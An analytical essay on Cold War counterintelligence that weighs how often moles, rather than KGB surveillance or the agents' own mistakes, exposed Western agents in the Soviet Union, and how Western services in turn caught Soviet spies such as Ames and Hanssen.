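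This evidence could reduce the number of agents whose loss moles explain to nine of the 16, or 56%, the smallest possible majority. That figure assumes that the KGB told the truth about the five cases it blamed on poor methods, and that Bokhan and Poleshchuk were two other agents on the CIA's list whom no mole exposed. If surveillance had found one more agent, moles would explain only half of the losses.

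This test is deliberately harsh, because it accepts the KGB's cover story and counts both unexplained cases as evidence against moles. If surveillance had supplied the first lead for only two of the 16, moles would account for 14, or 88%. The true figure is probably closer to 88% than to 56%, assuming that a mole named the rest before the KGB suspected them. But no published list shows when the KGB first became interested in each agent, so a precise figure would be guesswork.

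These two years were also unusual because Howard, Ames and Hanssen all sold information to the KGB in 1985. Even if moles caused nearly all the losses of agents in those years, they could have caused a much smaller share in years when the KGB had no such sources.

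## What Soviet surveillance caught without a mole

The best evidence against the claim about moles comes from before 1985. The KGB arrested Pyotr Popov in 1959, Oleg Penkovsky in 1962 and Anatoly Filatov in 1977, and nobody has shown that a mole named any of them. All three were GRU officers, and the CIA counted at least Popov and Penkovsky among its best sources. If surveillance found them, the KGB could catch important agents without help from inside a Western service.

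### How the KGB watched foreigners in Moscow

Tens of thousands of KGB officers worked in Moscow in the early 1960s, many of them under cover to watch foreigners, according to The Moscow Times' *Moscow's 1960s British Community*. James Olson told CNN (2016) that the KGB "ran that city" and had people in every housing block. Oleg Kalugin, a former KGB general, said in the same programme that the KGB also watched every Soviet citizen who dealt with foreign organisations.

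KGB teams followed diplomats on foot and by car, while militiamen at the embassy gates noted who came and went. The KGB also bugged flats and offices. In 1984 the Americans discovered that electric typewriters at their Moscow embassy contained devices that transmitted what the typists wrote. These devices could have exposed an agent without a mole's help, though nobody has publicly traced an arrest to them.

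In August 1985 the United States accused the KGB of using a tracking chemical that became known as spy dust. The KGB put it on objects that Americans handled, such as steering wheels and doorknobs, and it rubbed off on whatever they touched next. Traces on a Soviet official's papers would suggest that he had met an American. But diplomats shook many hands, so the KGB still needed some idea of whose papers to test.

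All these methods worked best against people the KGB already suspected of being intelligence officers. The CIA exploited this by giving its officers dull routines, so that bored surveillance teams would move on to someone else. One officer drove into the embassy as a dinner guest and left disguised in another car. He then put on workman's clothes, ate a lot of garlic and splashed himself with vodka before meeting Tolkachev. Later the CIA used a pop-up dummy called a "Jack-in-the-Box". The case officer jumped from a slowly moving car just after it turned a corner, and the dummy took his place before the KGB's car came round the same corner. Royden writes that the CIA used this trick sparingly because the KGB soon noticed that somebody was missing and retaliated by letting down tyres and following everyone more closely.

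### How the state watched its own officials

In some ways, Soviet officials were easier to watch because the state decided where they worked and whether they could travel. The ministries that approved foreign postings could supply employees' handwriting samples. Tour groups and delegations usually included a KGB informer. The KGB also kept files on Soviet communities abroad and could check who had bought a car after coming home.

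Even so, officials with unusual freedom could explain away a lot. In January 1956 Popov was staying at a hotel in Stralsund, East Germany, with his chief, a full colonel. He told the colonel he was going out for a walk and a drink, then knocked on the door of a British officer in the same hotel and asked for help getting back in touch with the CIA.

Popov later boarded the wrong train on his way to a secret meeting in West Berlin and rode non-stop through the western half of the city to Potsdam, where a Soviet soldier stopped him. The sergeant on duty let him travel back but reported him, and Popov's superior reprimanded him for crossing West Berlin without permission, according to the CIA's *Popov, The Conformist Who Failed* (2022). The controls had worked up to this point, but the superior treated the report as a careless officer's breach of travel rules. That was a reasonable reading,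 since Popov often forgot arrangements.

### Tolkachev and the rules at his institute

Adolf Tolkachev's case is the best test of security in a Soviet workplace. Staff at his institute could borrow any number of secret documents from its library if they returned them the same day. Tolkachev hid them under his coat and took them home at lunchtime, when his wife was at work and his son was at school. He clamped a camera to the back of a chair, photographed the pages and returned the documents.

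In December 1979 the institute began requiring staff to leave their building passes at the library whenever they borrowed a document. Tolkachev could not go home without his pass, so he had to photograph documents in the men's toilet with miniature cameras. The institute dropped the rule in February 1980 after staff complained. Most of them were women, many of whom shopped during the lunch break, but the library closed for lunch, so those with documents on loan could not get their passes back.

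The rule returned in 1981, and the institute tightened it the following year. Royden's account gives a rough idea of what the CIA lost as a result.

| Rule in force | What Tolkachev delivered |
|---|---|
| No pass rule (autumn 1979) | More than 150 rolls of film at two meetings |
| Library holds the pass (December 1979 to February 1980) | Four miniature cameras, with up to about 100 frames each |
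| No pass rule (spring 1980) | Almost 200 rolls at one meeting |
| Library holds the pass (by November 1981) | Several rolls in December, then more than a dozen in February 1982 |
| Most staff hand in their passes whenever they leave the building (by December 1982) | More than a dozen rolls at each of two meetings in spring 1983 |

A rule that one librarian could enforce seems to have cut his output of film by about nine-tenths, but it did not stop him. He sometimes got his pass back by telling the library that his boss was reading the documents. The CIA also forged a pass for him but twice got the colour wrong, so he tore a piece off his real pass for its technicians to match. By the time he had used the forgery successfully, the institute had introduced a new design.

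The library's records were more dangerous to him. He had to sign for every document and get written permission to see papers from other institutes. He told the CIA that if the KGB suspected a leak, his sign-out card would quickly make him the leading suspect. The CIA forged a card with fewer documents on it, and he swapped it for the real one in March 1981.

In April 1983 the institute's security staff urgently asked for a list of everyone with access to information about a fighter aircraft's target-recognition system. Tolkachev had given the CIA material on that system the month before. He took the next day off, drove to his country house and burned everything he could, including money, then threw the charred metal parts out of the car on the way home. For several days he put a poison pill under his tongue whenever his boss called him in. But nobody arrested him, and by November he was meeting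 his case officer again.

Neither known mole explains this inquiry. Howard is not thought to have contacted the KGB until at least 1984, and Ames did so only in 1985. The CIA had not sent Tolkachev's March report to anyone outside the agency before June, though Royden points out that a leak from within the CIA was still possible. The inquiry could also have been unrelated to Tolkachev's spying. If it was related, it was the closest internal surveillance came to him, and it had apparently been narrowed to a list of names.

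The KGB could have found other evidence against Tolkachev. He had bought a car and a country house, probably in part with CIA money, but Royden found no sign that either purchase contributed to his arrest. Tolkachev was still photographing documents in January 1985. Royden thinks Howard, the first of the two moles who gave Tolkachev away, may have done so as early as September 1984, before the earliest date the Senate committee gives for a meeting between Howard and the KGB.

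### Popov and the letter sent by mistake

Popov offered his services in Vienna on New Year's Day 1953 by handing a letter to an American vice consul. He worked for the CIA there and in Germany for nearly six years. His trouble began with Milica, an Austrian woman he had once employed as an agent and still wrote to. In October 1958 the Austrian police arrested another GRU officer who had got drunk and tried to force his way into her flat. The GRU looked into her background, found Popov's name and questioned him about their letters.

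By then she really was an informant for the Austrian police, so the GRU had good reason to worry about her. It called Popov back to Moscow and dismissed him for misconduct. He told the CIA that the GRU had other reasons too, including suspicion over a Soviet spy in New York and over an American student he had supposedly recruited. The CIA had supplied the student to help his career.

In January 1959 Popov briefly met a CIA officer at a Moscow bus stop. A second officer was carrying a letter in secret writing, to be posted to Popov's home only if the meeting failed. According to a case summary released by the CIA (2022), the meeting succeeded, but the officers misunderstood a signal and the second officer posted the letter anyway. The KGB arrested Popov in February and made him continue the meetings under its control until the autumn.

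Yuri Nosenko, a KGB officer who later defected, said the letter gave Popov away. Graves, in *Was CIA's "greatest agent handler" a KGB mole*, quotes him as saying that watchers saw an American attaché post it while routinely tailing him. The KGB then followed Popov to a meeting. Bagley, one of Nosenko's CIA handlers, came to believe that Nosenko was a plant. If so, the KGB could have invented the story to hide a mole. But the CIA's own records confirm that one of its officers posted the letter by mistake, so the letter was real, even if the KGB could have lied about its role in exposing Popov.

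Gateway to Russia's *How a Soviet military intelligence officer became the first CIA double agent* also treats the letter as the decisive evidence, but dates it to late 1958. The CIA's date is more likely to be right, since the CIA posted the letter. Gateway to Russia adds that the KGB caught Popov at a railway station with a ticket to Helsinki.

Some evidence also suggests that a mole played a part. George Blake had passed the KGB a Western report, based on information from Popov, of a speech by Marshal Zhukov, the Soviet defence minister. The KGB could therefore have known for some time that somebody in Germany was leaking. In September 1959 Popov slipped the CIA a hidden message, written on eight scraps of paper, saying that his interrogators had been very interested in something to do with Zhukov. The CIA at first thought the message was a hoax, but accepted it as genuine after later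 analysis.

The CIA's analysts thought the KGB was using the questions to find out whether it had caught the man behind the report. If so, Blake had told the KGB that there was a leak but had not led it to Popov. Either way, the letter gave the KGB enough reason to investigate Popov, so surveillance is the more likely first lead.

### Penkovsky

In the usual account, KGB teams following Janet Chisholm, the wife of an MI6 officer in Moscow, noticed that she kept meeting a Soviet man, who turned out to be Penkovsky. This too may have started with Blake, who had known her in Berlin and could have given the KGB a special reason to follow her. But Blake was arrested before she began meeting Penkovsky, and the KGB might well have followed a British diplomat's wife anyway.

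Others think the KGB knew about Penkovsky earlier. Duns, in *The Slow Drip Of History*, writes that a CIA officer who had worked on the case still doubted the KGB's story around 2011, though his doubts may have come from a book by Bagley. Graves, in *A telling "No"*, recounts that Nosenko and another CIA officer remembered Nosenko saying that the KGB had seen an American embassy officer check a dead drop in December 1960, but Bagley denied that Nosenko had said so. If the KGB did see the American, surveillance might have found the drop before the CIA and MI6 began meeting Penkovsky. None of this identifies a mole who knew Penkovsky's name, so his case counts here as a probable success for surveillance.

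### Ogorodnik and the translator Koecher

The CIA recruited Aleksandr Ogorodnik, a Soviet diplomat, in Colombia in 1973 and codenamed him TRIGON. He went home in October 1974 and took a job at the Foreign Ministry that let him read cables to and from Soviet embassies worldwide. The KGB arrested him on 22 June 1977. He asked to write his confession with his own pen, bit into the poison capsule hidden inside it, and died.

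Igor Peretrukhin, a KGB officer who worked on the Ogorodnik case, credited good detective work in a later book. CIA's *TRIGON* says the first information came from a mole, Karel Koecher. Koecher and his wife Hana had moved to the United States in 1965 as agents of Czechoslovak state security. From 1973 he worked for the CIA on contract, transcribing bugged conversations in Soviet-bloc embassies. Martha Peterson, the CIA officer who serviced Ogorodnik's dead drops in Moscow, also blames Koecher, according to *Ex CIA officer sheds light* (Fitsanakis, 2020). A Russian-side account, Espionage History Archive's *The Death of Trigon* (2015), presents Koecher's role as a claim by Western experts.

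*The “Rino” Case* (Žáček, 2022) uses Koecher's Czechoslovak file to reconstruct what he reported at the time. In August 1974 Koecher told a Czechoslovak officer in Zurich that the CIA was preparing to recruit someone on the Soviet staff in Bogotá, but he didn't know whom. The Czechoslovaks told the KGB in September. The following March, Koecher named three Soviet officials in Bogotá who interested the CIA. One was "Sasha Agaronik", plainly Ogorodnik, who had his own car and plenty of money.

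But Koecher thought Ogorodnik might be the head of the local KGB station and would probably refuse the CIA. He considered another of the three, Viktor Fedyanin, the most likely to give in. In May 1975 he recommended watching Fedyanin more closely, though he stressed that he had nothing specific against him. He also thought the recruitment had taken place in the summer of 1974, about a year after it actually did.

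Some Western accounts attribute much more to Koecher. *Martha Peterson and TRIGON as Seen by the Russians* (2020), an article on Peterson's website, says he handled transcripts of the CIA's conversations with Ogorodnik. If he had read them, he would hardly have pointed to Fedyanin.

Still, with only three names, the KGB could have investigated each man and found the right one. The difficulty is explaining why this would have taken two years while Ogorodnik was reading secret cables in Moscow. Perhaps the KGB was protecting Koecher. When Koecher passed on a tip about a CIA agent recruited in Tehran, a Czechoslovak officer in New York warned that any visible action would expose him to the CIA as the source. Or the KGB may have set Koecher's list aside and found Ogorodnik later by other means.

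A mole probably supplied the first lead, because Koecher gave the KGB Ogorodnik's name and nobody has described an earlier lead. Even if Koecher's tip started the investigation, detectives did much of the work after that, so Peretrukhin's account would be only partly wrong.

The KGB's surveillance of Peterson was poor. She worked in Moscow for almost 18 months without the KGB noticing what she did, which the CIA attributes to the KGB's low opinion of women as intelligence officers. Igor Prelin, another KGB veteran, called that explanation nonsense, since the KGB used women itself. Peretrukhin wrote that the KGB had looked at her and lost interest. On 28 June 1977, after Ogorodnik's death, watchers waited at a drop site for a man in a car, and she walked past them. They caught her at a different site on 15 July and learned who she was only when they found her diplomatic card.

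### Filatov and two thousand samples of handwriting

The clearest success for surveillance is the case of Anatoly Filatov, a GRU major whom the CIA recruited in Algeria in 1974. He returned to Moscow in September 1976. A secret 1985 KGB training manual, translated by Goldmanis in *How to Catch a Spy who Uses Numbers Stations?*, describes the hunt for him.

On 21 January and 6 February 1977, KGB radio monitors picked up coded messages from a CIA transmitter in Frankfurt. On 9 February, postal censors opened a letter to the United States, supposedly from an English tourist. On the blank side, they found 353 groups of numbers in secret writing. They copied the letter and sent it on, so the CIA would not realise they had seen it. A second letter turned up on 22 March. Both had been posted in central Moscow.

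The KGB reasoned that the writer had probably lived abroad and returned in 1976, when the radio broadcasts began. It collected handwriting from several ministries and other state bodies, including the GRU, and between March and May compared samples from more than 2,000 people with the letters. A few looked similar, and Filatov's was the closest match. He had also come home at the right time from a country where the CIA had been trying hard to recruit Soviet citizens.

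The KGB then needed proof, so it watched Filatov's flat with an optical device from 300 to 400 metres away. When his wife took the children to visit relatives, two KGB agents shared her train compartment and tried to get at her keys. The KGB moved the upstairs neighbours out on a pretext and installed cameras in Filatov's flat while he was at work. In August it filmed him writing down numbers broadcast in German and struggling for about two hours to decode them. It also treated his office, home and mailbox with a chemical to help trace his letters.

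The KGB secretly arrested Filatov on 17 August. On 1 September, under KGB control, he rang the American embassy and read out the agreed numbers to confirm a drop. The next night the KGB caught a CIA officer named Crockett and his wife as she dropped a package for Filatov from their car. Some accounts say the KGB arrested Filatov during this exchange, which is probably what it wanted people to believe.

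According to the manual, the Second Chief Directorate "had received data" at the start of 1977 pointing to a new American agent. The manual does not identify the source, which could have been a mole. But the KGB would not have needed to compare 2,000 people's handwriting if a mole had given it a useful description, and a warning that there was an agent somewhere in the Soviet Union would not have led it to Filatov.

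Goldmanis finds the story a little too perfect and suspects some propaganda, even in a secret document. KGB instructors had an obvious reason to leave out luck and mistakes, and perhaps a mole too. But they were writing for their own officers, so the manual is better evidence than a story the KGB planted on the CIA. The arrest came about seven months after the first intercepted message, which suggests that the KGB could find an agent quite quickly once it had something he had written.

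### Vetrov

Vladimir Vetrov was a KGB officer who gave French intelligence thousands of documents about Soviet theft of Western technology. He met his French contacts in Moscow for about a year, apparently without arousing suspicion. In February 1982 he stabbed his mistress in a parked car and killed a man who came to the window. A court sent him to prison for murder, and the KGB learned about his spying only while he was there.

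In the usual version, Vetrov gave himself away in prison through his letters and boasts. But when France expelled 47 Soviet officials in April 1983, it also showed the Soviets a document that helped point to him. The KGB shot him in 1985. Reading a prisoner's letters is a form of surveillance, but the KGB could read his only because he was in prison for murder, so it seems fairest to class the first lead as his own mistake.

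### A tally and a rough rate of detection

The table includes the agents from 1985 and 1986 whose cases can be dated. "Years as a spy" ends at the agent's arrest or recall, except for Vetrov, where it ends at his arrest for murder.

| Agent | Years as a spy | Most likely first lead | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyotr Popov | 6 | Surveillance | Fair |
| Oleg Penkovsky | 1½ | Surveillance | Low |
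| Aleksandr Ogorodnik | 4 | Mole | Low |
| Anatoly Filatov | 3 | Surveillance | Fair |
| Vladimir Vetrov | 1 | His own mistake | Fair |
| Dmitri Polyakov | 19 | Mole | Fair |
| Adolf Tolkachev | 7 | Mole | High |
| Valeriy Martynov | 3½ | Mole | High |
| Sergey Motorin | 5 | Mole | High |
| Oleg Gordievsky | 11 | Unknown | |
| Sergei Bokhan | 10 | Unknown | |
| Leonid Poleshchuk | Unclear | Unknown | |

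Moles probably exposed the spy in five of the 12 cases, surveillance in three and a mistake in one. Five is a majority only of the nine cases with a likely cause, and moles would lose that majority if something else exposed Ogorodnik.

The proportion exposed by moles changes if we include all 16 recruited agents the CIA counted as lost in 1985 and 1986, rather than only the few famous ones. Together with the first five men in the table, they make 21. Moles probably exposed 14 of the 16, which with Ogorodnik makes 15 of the 21, or 71%. On the harshest reading of those two years, moles exposed nine of the 16, which would lower the total to ten of 21, or 48%.

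The claim about moles depends heavily on two bad years. Before 1985, surveillance has the better record in the few well-documented cases. Even on the likelier figures, another nine important agents caught by surveillance alone would reduce the moles' share to exactly half. There were certainly other arrests between the 1950s and 1984, and nobody has published a full list that gives the first lead in each case.

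The table also gives a rough rate at which surveillance caught agents. Without Poleshchuk, the 11 men spied for a total of about 71 years. Surveillance caught three of them, or about 4% a year (3 ÷ 71). At that rate, an agent would have about a 65% chance of lasting ten years if surveillance were the only danger. With only three cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 12%, even if all three are classified correctly.

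The average also combines Moscow and foreign postings, which had different rates. The KGB caught all three men in the Soviet Union, but many of the 71 years were spent abroad. If about 25 of those years were spent in the Soviet Union, which is a guess, the rate there would be 12% a year, and an agent would have only a slightly better than even chance of lasting five years in Moscow.

Either rate is far too low to explain the CIA's loss of 16 agents in 1985 and 1986. A service with 20 agents would expect to lose one or two over two years at 4% a year, and about five at 12%.

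The sample could be misleading in both directions. It leaves out most agents who retired without being caught, and including them would lower the rate. Agents whom the KGB caught within weeks would raise it, but they are probably missing too because they produced little and nobody wrote books about them. The claim also requires that the CIA ranked Filatov among its best agents, which is unclear.

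### What surveillance achieved even when it found nobody

Surveillance made contact with agents in Moscow rare. Peterson and Ogorodnik worked together for nearly two years without meeting, and exchanged packages about once a month. In May 1982 the CIA paused its meetings with Tolkachev as a precaution. Heavy surveillance then prevented several planned meetings, and the CIA could not reach him again until December, when it used the pop-up dummy for the first time. In the autumn of 1983 he waited at two meeting places for case officers who did not come because they could not shake off the KGB.

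Surveillance also discouraged volunteers. In Vienna, Popov wrote a letter proposing a meeting that same evening, but in Moscow, Tolkachev spent "hours and hours" walking around looking for American cars, and often returned to one without daring to approach it. In March 1978, more than a year after his first note, he wrote that he would give up if nobody answered this time. A less stubborn volunteer would probably have given up earlier without the CIA ever hearing of him.

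One reason for the delay was that the KGB had recently caught other agents. When headquarters turned Tolkachev down again in January 1978, it mentioned that two case officers had to leave Moscow in 1977 after their cases failed. These were almost certainly Peterson and Crockett. By catching Filatov, the KGB's postal censors may therefore have helped keep Tolkachev's secrets from the CIA for several more months, without knowing that Tolkachev existed.

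Once the KGB had a suspect's name, it could use surveillance to get proof, and sometimes this meant not following CIA officers. Peretrukhin writes that on the night of Peterson's arrest the KGB stopped following the CIA officers it knew about, so that none of them would turn back, and waited at the bridge. Eight years later, on 5 June 1985, heavy surveillance forced Tolkachev's case officer to turn back. On 13 June he saw nobody following him on his way to the meeting place, where more than a dozen KGB men in camouflage were hiding in the bushes.

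## How Western services caught Soviet spies by the same means

In most of the famous cases of Soviet spies caught in the West, the first lead came from somebody inside a Soviet-bloc service. The FBI and MI5 never had the KGB's powers at home. They couldn't put an informer in every housing block or decide who travelled abroad, and they needed evidence that would stand up in court. They missed some very damaging spies for many years, but their successes suggest that watching one's own officials was not the main way to catch spies.

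### Yurchenko's two leads

When Vitaly Yurchenko defected in August 1985, he told the CIA that cables he had seen the year before described a KGB source called "Robert", a former CIA employee. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, the CIA soon worked out that Robert was Howard.

While Yurchenko was talking in Washington, Howard was in Vienna meeting the KGB, which warned him that an officer who knew about his case had gone missing. The FBI confronted Howard on 19 September. Two days later he escaped the FBI by slipping out of a car his wife was driving in Santa Fe, using a home-made version of the dummy trick the CIA had taught him for Moscow.

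Yurchenko also led the FBI to Ronald Pelton, a former analyst at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Yurchenko had met Pelton at the Soviet embassy in Washington in January 1980 but couldn't remember his name. The FBI had tapped the embassy's telephone and recorded Pelton's call to arrange the visit, but for more than five years nobody could identify the caller. After Yurchenko said that the visitor had worked for the NSA, the FBI played the recording to people there, and former colleagues recognised Pelton's voice.

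American surveillance had recorded Pelton on the day he volunteered, but the recording was useless until a KGB officer said where Pelton had worked. The KGB did better with Filatov's letters, but it could collect handwriting from several ministries without explaining why, an advantage the FBI lacked. The FBI could not realistically have played the Pelton tape in every government office in Washington.

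### Other officers who named Soviet spies

Western services had been catching spies through sources inside Soviet-bloc intelligence services for decades. Michael Goleniewski, a Polish intelligence officer, wrote to the CIA anonymously for more than two years before he defected in January 1961. His information led to Blake in MI6 and Felfe in West Germany. Polyakov is usually credited with exposing Frank Bossard, who sold British guided-missile documents to the GRU and went to prison in 1965.

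Oleg Lyalin, who belonged to a KGB department that planned sabotage and assassinations, arrived in London in April 1969 under cover as a trade official. *The Defector* (Miller, 2026), a review of a book about him, dates his defection to 3 September 1971. One of his sources was Siraj Abdoolcader, a clerk who handled vehicle registrations for the Greater London Council. Abdoolcader gave the KGB information about the vehicles that British surveillance teams used, which a KGB officer could use to check whether the car behind him belonged to MI5.

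Later that month Britain expelled 90 Soviet officials and barred another 15 from returning. Ministers had been considering mass expulsions before Lyalin defected, and MI5 had already identified many of the officers, so he doesn't deserve credit for the whole list. His information also led to investigations in Boston, New York, San Francisco and Washington. Miller points out that nobody outside government can say how much they achieved. Britain still refuses to release its files on Lyalin, and the FBI has withheld 3,988 pages of its own.

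### Moles who exposed other moles

David Barnett left the CIA in 1970 and went into business in Indonesia. In 1976, short of money, he sold the KGB what he remembered of his CIA work. According to American accounts, he was exposed by Vladimir Piguzov, a KGB officer whom the CIA had recruited in Indonesia. Barnett pleaded guilty in 1980. In 1985 Ames named Piguzov to the KGB, and the Soviet authorities executed him.

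Clyde Lee Conrad, a retired US Army sergeant in West Germany who sold NATO war plans to Hungarian intelligence, seems to have been caught in a similar way. Vladimir Vasilyev, a GRU colonel in Budapest, reportedly provided the lead. By the time the West German police arrested Conrad in 1988, Ames had betrayed Vasilyev too.

Ames and Hanssen both named American sources in the KGB partly to protect themselves. FBI agent Stefan Pluta's *Affidavit in Support of Criminal Complaint, Arrest Warrant and Search Warrants* attributes this motive to Hanssen. Suppose, for illustration, that the CIA has ten sources in the KGB, and each has a 3% chance per year of hearing something that identifies the mole. The mole has about a 6% chance of lasting nine years (0.97^90). If he betrays nine of the ten at the start, his chance rises to about 76% (0.97^9). He also protects every other KGB mole whom those nine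 might have exposed. Ames's big delivery of names in June 1985 may therefore have helped Hanssen, who didn't approach the KGB until October.

The KGB had the same interest. In 1989 it gave Ames a nine-page letter with questions to answer when he returned to CIA headquarters. Its top priority was information about Soviets spying for the CIA and other American services.

A mole can also take part in debriefing a defector who might expose him. Ames questioned Yurchenko 20 times and was sometimes alone with him. As far as anyone knows, Yurchenko had never heard of Ames. If he had, he might have given the first hint of it to Ames himself.

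### How the CIA found Ames

Ames is the main exception. In November 1989 a colleague told the CIA's Counterintelligence Center that he was living beyond his means. Ames had seemed to have little money before he went to Rome, and now he had an expensive house in Arlington. The colleague knew that Ames's wife's family was not rich, and that Ames had had access to the lost cases. Under the rules used for Soviet agents in earlier sections, this counts as a denunciation, prompted by Ames's carelessness with money.

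The tip was good, but unexplained money can have an innocent source. In 1988 the CIA had begun investigating another SE Division employee who knew about some of the lost cases, had trouble with polygraph tests and was spending far more than his salary. After about a year it learned that the money came from his spouse's inheritance. Ames had prepared much the same story. In July 1991 a CIA officer in Bogotá reported that Ames's wife came from a prominent family that had once given away land worth several million dollars for a sports ground. Ames had also passed his polygraph test that spring, so the investigators put his case on hold.

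Investigators returned to Ames's finances in the spring of 1992. The credit card companies reported that Ames and his wife charged as much as $30,000 a month. CIA and FBI files contained the dates of his meetings in 1985 and 1986 with the Soviet diplomat Chuvakhin, including many that Ames had never reported. In August a CIA investigator compared these dates with Ames's bank statements and found that he had usually deposited a large sum of cash on the next business day.

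Suppose an innocent person made large cash deposits at random on one business day in 20. The chance that he would make one on the business day after each of three particular meetings would be 1 in 8,000. Even among 198 suspects who had all had such meetings, the chance of an innocent match would be only about 2%.

The investigators did not need a source in Moscow for any of this. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General found that the records were available by 1987 and 1988, but neither the CIA nor the FBI asked for them until the summer of 1992. Checking the finances of the forty or so CIA employees who had known about all the lost agents would have taken far less work than the KGB's search for Filatov's handwriting.

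The FBI still had to prove its case, so from the spring of 1993 it tapped Ames's telephone, put a tracking device in his car and searched his rubbish, where it found a torn note about a meeting in Bogotá. It never caught him with a Russian handler. It arrested him in February 1994 because he was about to fly to Moscow for a conference, and it could not postpone the trip again without alerting him.

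Some people think the official story leaves out a source. Aleksandr Zhomov, the KGB officer who had posed as GTPROLOGUE, later hunted for moles in Russian intelligence. He told Milton Bearden that someone inside the Russian security service had betrayed Ames, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Letup in Search for ‘the 4th Man’*. The Intercept (2022) reports that former CIA officer Robert Baer credits Aleksandr Zaporozhsky, a Russian intelligence officer, with information that led to Ames and Hanssen.

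American officials had a reason to hide a source, just as the KGB had a reason to hide Ames, so their praise for their own analysts deserves some of the same suspicion as the KGB's stories about brilliant surveillance. But the tip of 1989 and the bank records of 1992 are enough to explain how the CIA came to suspect Ames, and separate official inquiries describe both. A Russian source may have strengthened the case afterwards, but is less likely to have provided the first lead.

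### The search for better sources

In May 1987 the CIA and FBI agreed to look for Soviet intelligence officers anywhere in the world who might know why the agents had been lost, and to pay a high price if necessary. The effort lasted until Ames's arrest almost seven years later. The Senate committee judged that it had produced "relatively marginal results".

This counts against the idea that a service can find its moles simply by deciding to recruit the other side's officers. Of the officers described so far, Goleniewski, Polyakov and Yurchenko all volunteered. But the drive was unusually handicapped, because two of the people it was meant to expose were helping the KGB to frustrate it. In August 1992 Ames told the Russians about CIA plans to recruit Russian officials. In 1988 the FBI studied more than 50 operations, including recruitment attempts, that had gone wrong since 1986. The Justice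 Department's Office of the Inspector General later concluded that Hanssen had betrayed most of the significant ones.

Sources also wasted the investigators' time. In August 1990 a defector said that the KGB had recruited a CIA officer in the SE Division in the mid-1970s, a man with expensive tastes who had served in Moscow. The CIA spent more than a year trying to identify him before deciding the lead was unreliable. In October 1991 a CIA officer abroad passed on a report, supposedly from a KGB officer, about a Soviet-born mole who was still active. He had probably made it up to help his career or get money.

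An older and vaguer lead suggested that the KGB had penetrated one CIA office. By October 1988 an investigator had reviewed 90 of its employees and had ten suspects, but complained that there were "so many problem personalities" that nobody stood out. He was also the only investigator working on the losses of 1985 and 1986. In the spring of 1990 he put aside his inquiry into Ames's finances and went abroad to question a source about the office.

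The CIA also turned away Vasili Mitrokhin, an archivist in the KGB's First Chief Directorate who had spent 12 years making secret notes on its files and carrying them out in his shoes and socks. He then went to MI6, which got him out of Russia in 1992. *The Spy in the Archive* (Ericson, 2025), a review in the CIA's own journal, calls the refusal "almost inexplicable" because the CIA was hunting for a KGB mole at the time.

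It was a bad mistake, but it probably didn't delay the discovery of Ames. Mitrokhin stopped working in the archive in 1984, a year before Ames volunteered, so his notes could hardly have mentioned Ames. They were more useful for older cases. Ericson writes that they started or revived FBI investigations of Robert Lipka, formerly of the NSA; George Trofimoff, a US Army Reserve colonel; and Jack Barsky, a KGB illegal living in America.

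### The wrong man

Ames's spying could not explain all the FBI's losses, and the FBI also received reports of another mole who had done even more harm. It decided early on that this mole worked for the CIA. Its chief suspect was Brian Kelley, a CIA officer who specialised in Soviet illegals.

Kelley came under suspicion partly because of the case of Felix Bloch, a senior State Department official. In 1989 French intelligence saw Bloch meeting a KGB illegal in Paris. The FBI began to investigate, but the illegal soon telephoned Bloch to warn him. Someone had told the KGB about the investigation, and Kelley had worked on the case. The leak had actually come from Hanssen.

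The FBI tested Kelley by having a man pose as a Russian, come to his door and offer to help him escape. Kelley reported the visit to the CIA. Some investigators took the report as a sign of his cunning, so almost nothing he did could have cleared him.

The inspector general thought the FBI's initial choice of Kelley as a suspect was understandable. But the squad became so sure of his guilt that it stopped considering other explanations fairly. It produced a 70-page report for the Justice Department that presented Kelley as the most damaging spy since Ames, although several senior FBI managers doubted it. During the whole search, the FBI did not open even a preliminary inquiry into any of its own employees.

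The FBI had missed several chances to notice Hanssen. In August 1990 his brother-in-law Mark Wauck, also an FBI agent, heard that Hanssen's wife had found $5,000 in a drawer. He reported this and other worries to a supervisor, who did nothing. In 1993 Hanssen approached a GRU officer in a garage, said that he was in the FBI and had worked for the KGB as "Ramon Garcia", and tried to hand over a package, which the officer refused. The Russians, apparently thinking this was an official American provocation, protested to Washington. The FBI investigated without success, while Hanssen followed the investigation on the bureau's computers.

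In the spring of 1999 he also found the investigation of Kelley on the FBI's network. The mole the investigators were looking for was actually him. He went back to spying partly to warn the Russians about the investigation, so that they could save Kelley.

In late 2000 the FBI paid a KGB officer $7 million for the file on an anonymous spy, according to the encyclopedia article *Robert Hanssen*. The file did not contain the spy's name, because Hanssen had never told it to the KGB, but it included a recording of a telephone call the spy had made to a KGB officer in August 1986. The FBI expected the voice to be Kelley's, but it was Hanssen's, and fingerprints confirmed that he was the spy.

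The FBI gave Hanssen a new job at headquarters, where it could watch him more easily. It found $50,000 waiting for him at a dead drop on 12 February 2001 and arrested him six days later, after he left a package at another drop. The FBI later exonerated Kelley. *Riddle Resolved* (Stein, 2018) reported that David Wise's last book identified the informant.

Yurchenko had been able to expose Howard after only glancing at a few cables, but because Hanssen had stayed anonymous, the FBI needed physical evidence from the KGB's own file to identify him. By Pluta's figures, the Russians had paid Hanssen a little over $600,000 in cash and diamonds, and the FBI paid more than ten times that to find him.

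### Ten spies and how they were found

The table covers ten of the best-known people who spied for the Soviet bloc from inside Western intelligence services or armed forces, including two not yet mentioned. Geoffrey Prime was a linguist at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. His wife told the police about his spying in 1982, after they had arrested him for sexual assaults. John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, ran a spy ring with members of his family until his former wife reported him to the FBI.

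| Spy | Where he had worked | Years from first spying to exposure | Source of the first lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| George Blake | MI6 | About 9 | Officer in Polish intelligence |
| Heinz Felfe | West German foreign intelligence | 10 | Officer in Polish intelligence |
| David Barnett | CIA | 4 | Officer in the KGB |
| Geoffrey Prime | GCHQ | 14 | His wife |
| Edward Lee Howard | CIA | Under 1 | KGB defector |
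| Ronald Pelton | NSA | 5½ | KGB defector |
| John Walker | US Navy | 17 | His former wife |
| Clyde Lee Conrad | US Army | About 13 | Officer in the GRU, reportedly |
| Aldrich Ames | CIA | 9 | A colleague |
| Robert Hanssen | FBI | 21 | KGB officer who sold a file |

Someone from a Soviet-bloc service gave the first lead in seven of the ten cases. In two of those the source was a defector rather than a mole, so the strict count is five. The resulting range of 50% to 70% is close to the 48% to 71% of the West's Soviet-bloc agents whom moles exposed. The West relied more on defectors, presumably because far more Soviet officers wanted to live in America than American officers wanted to live in the Soviet Union.

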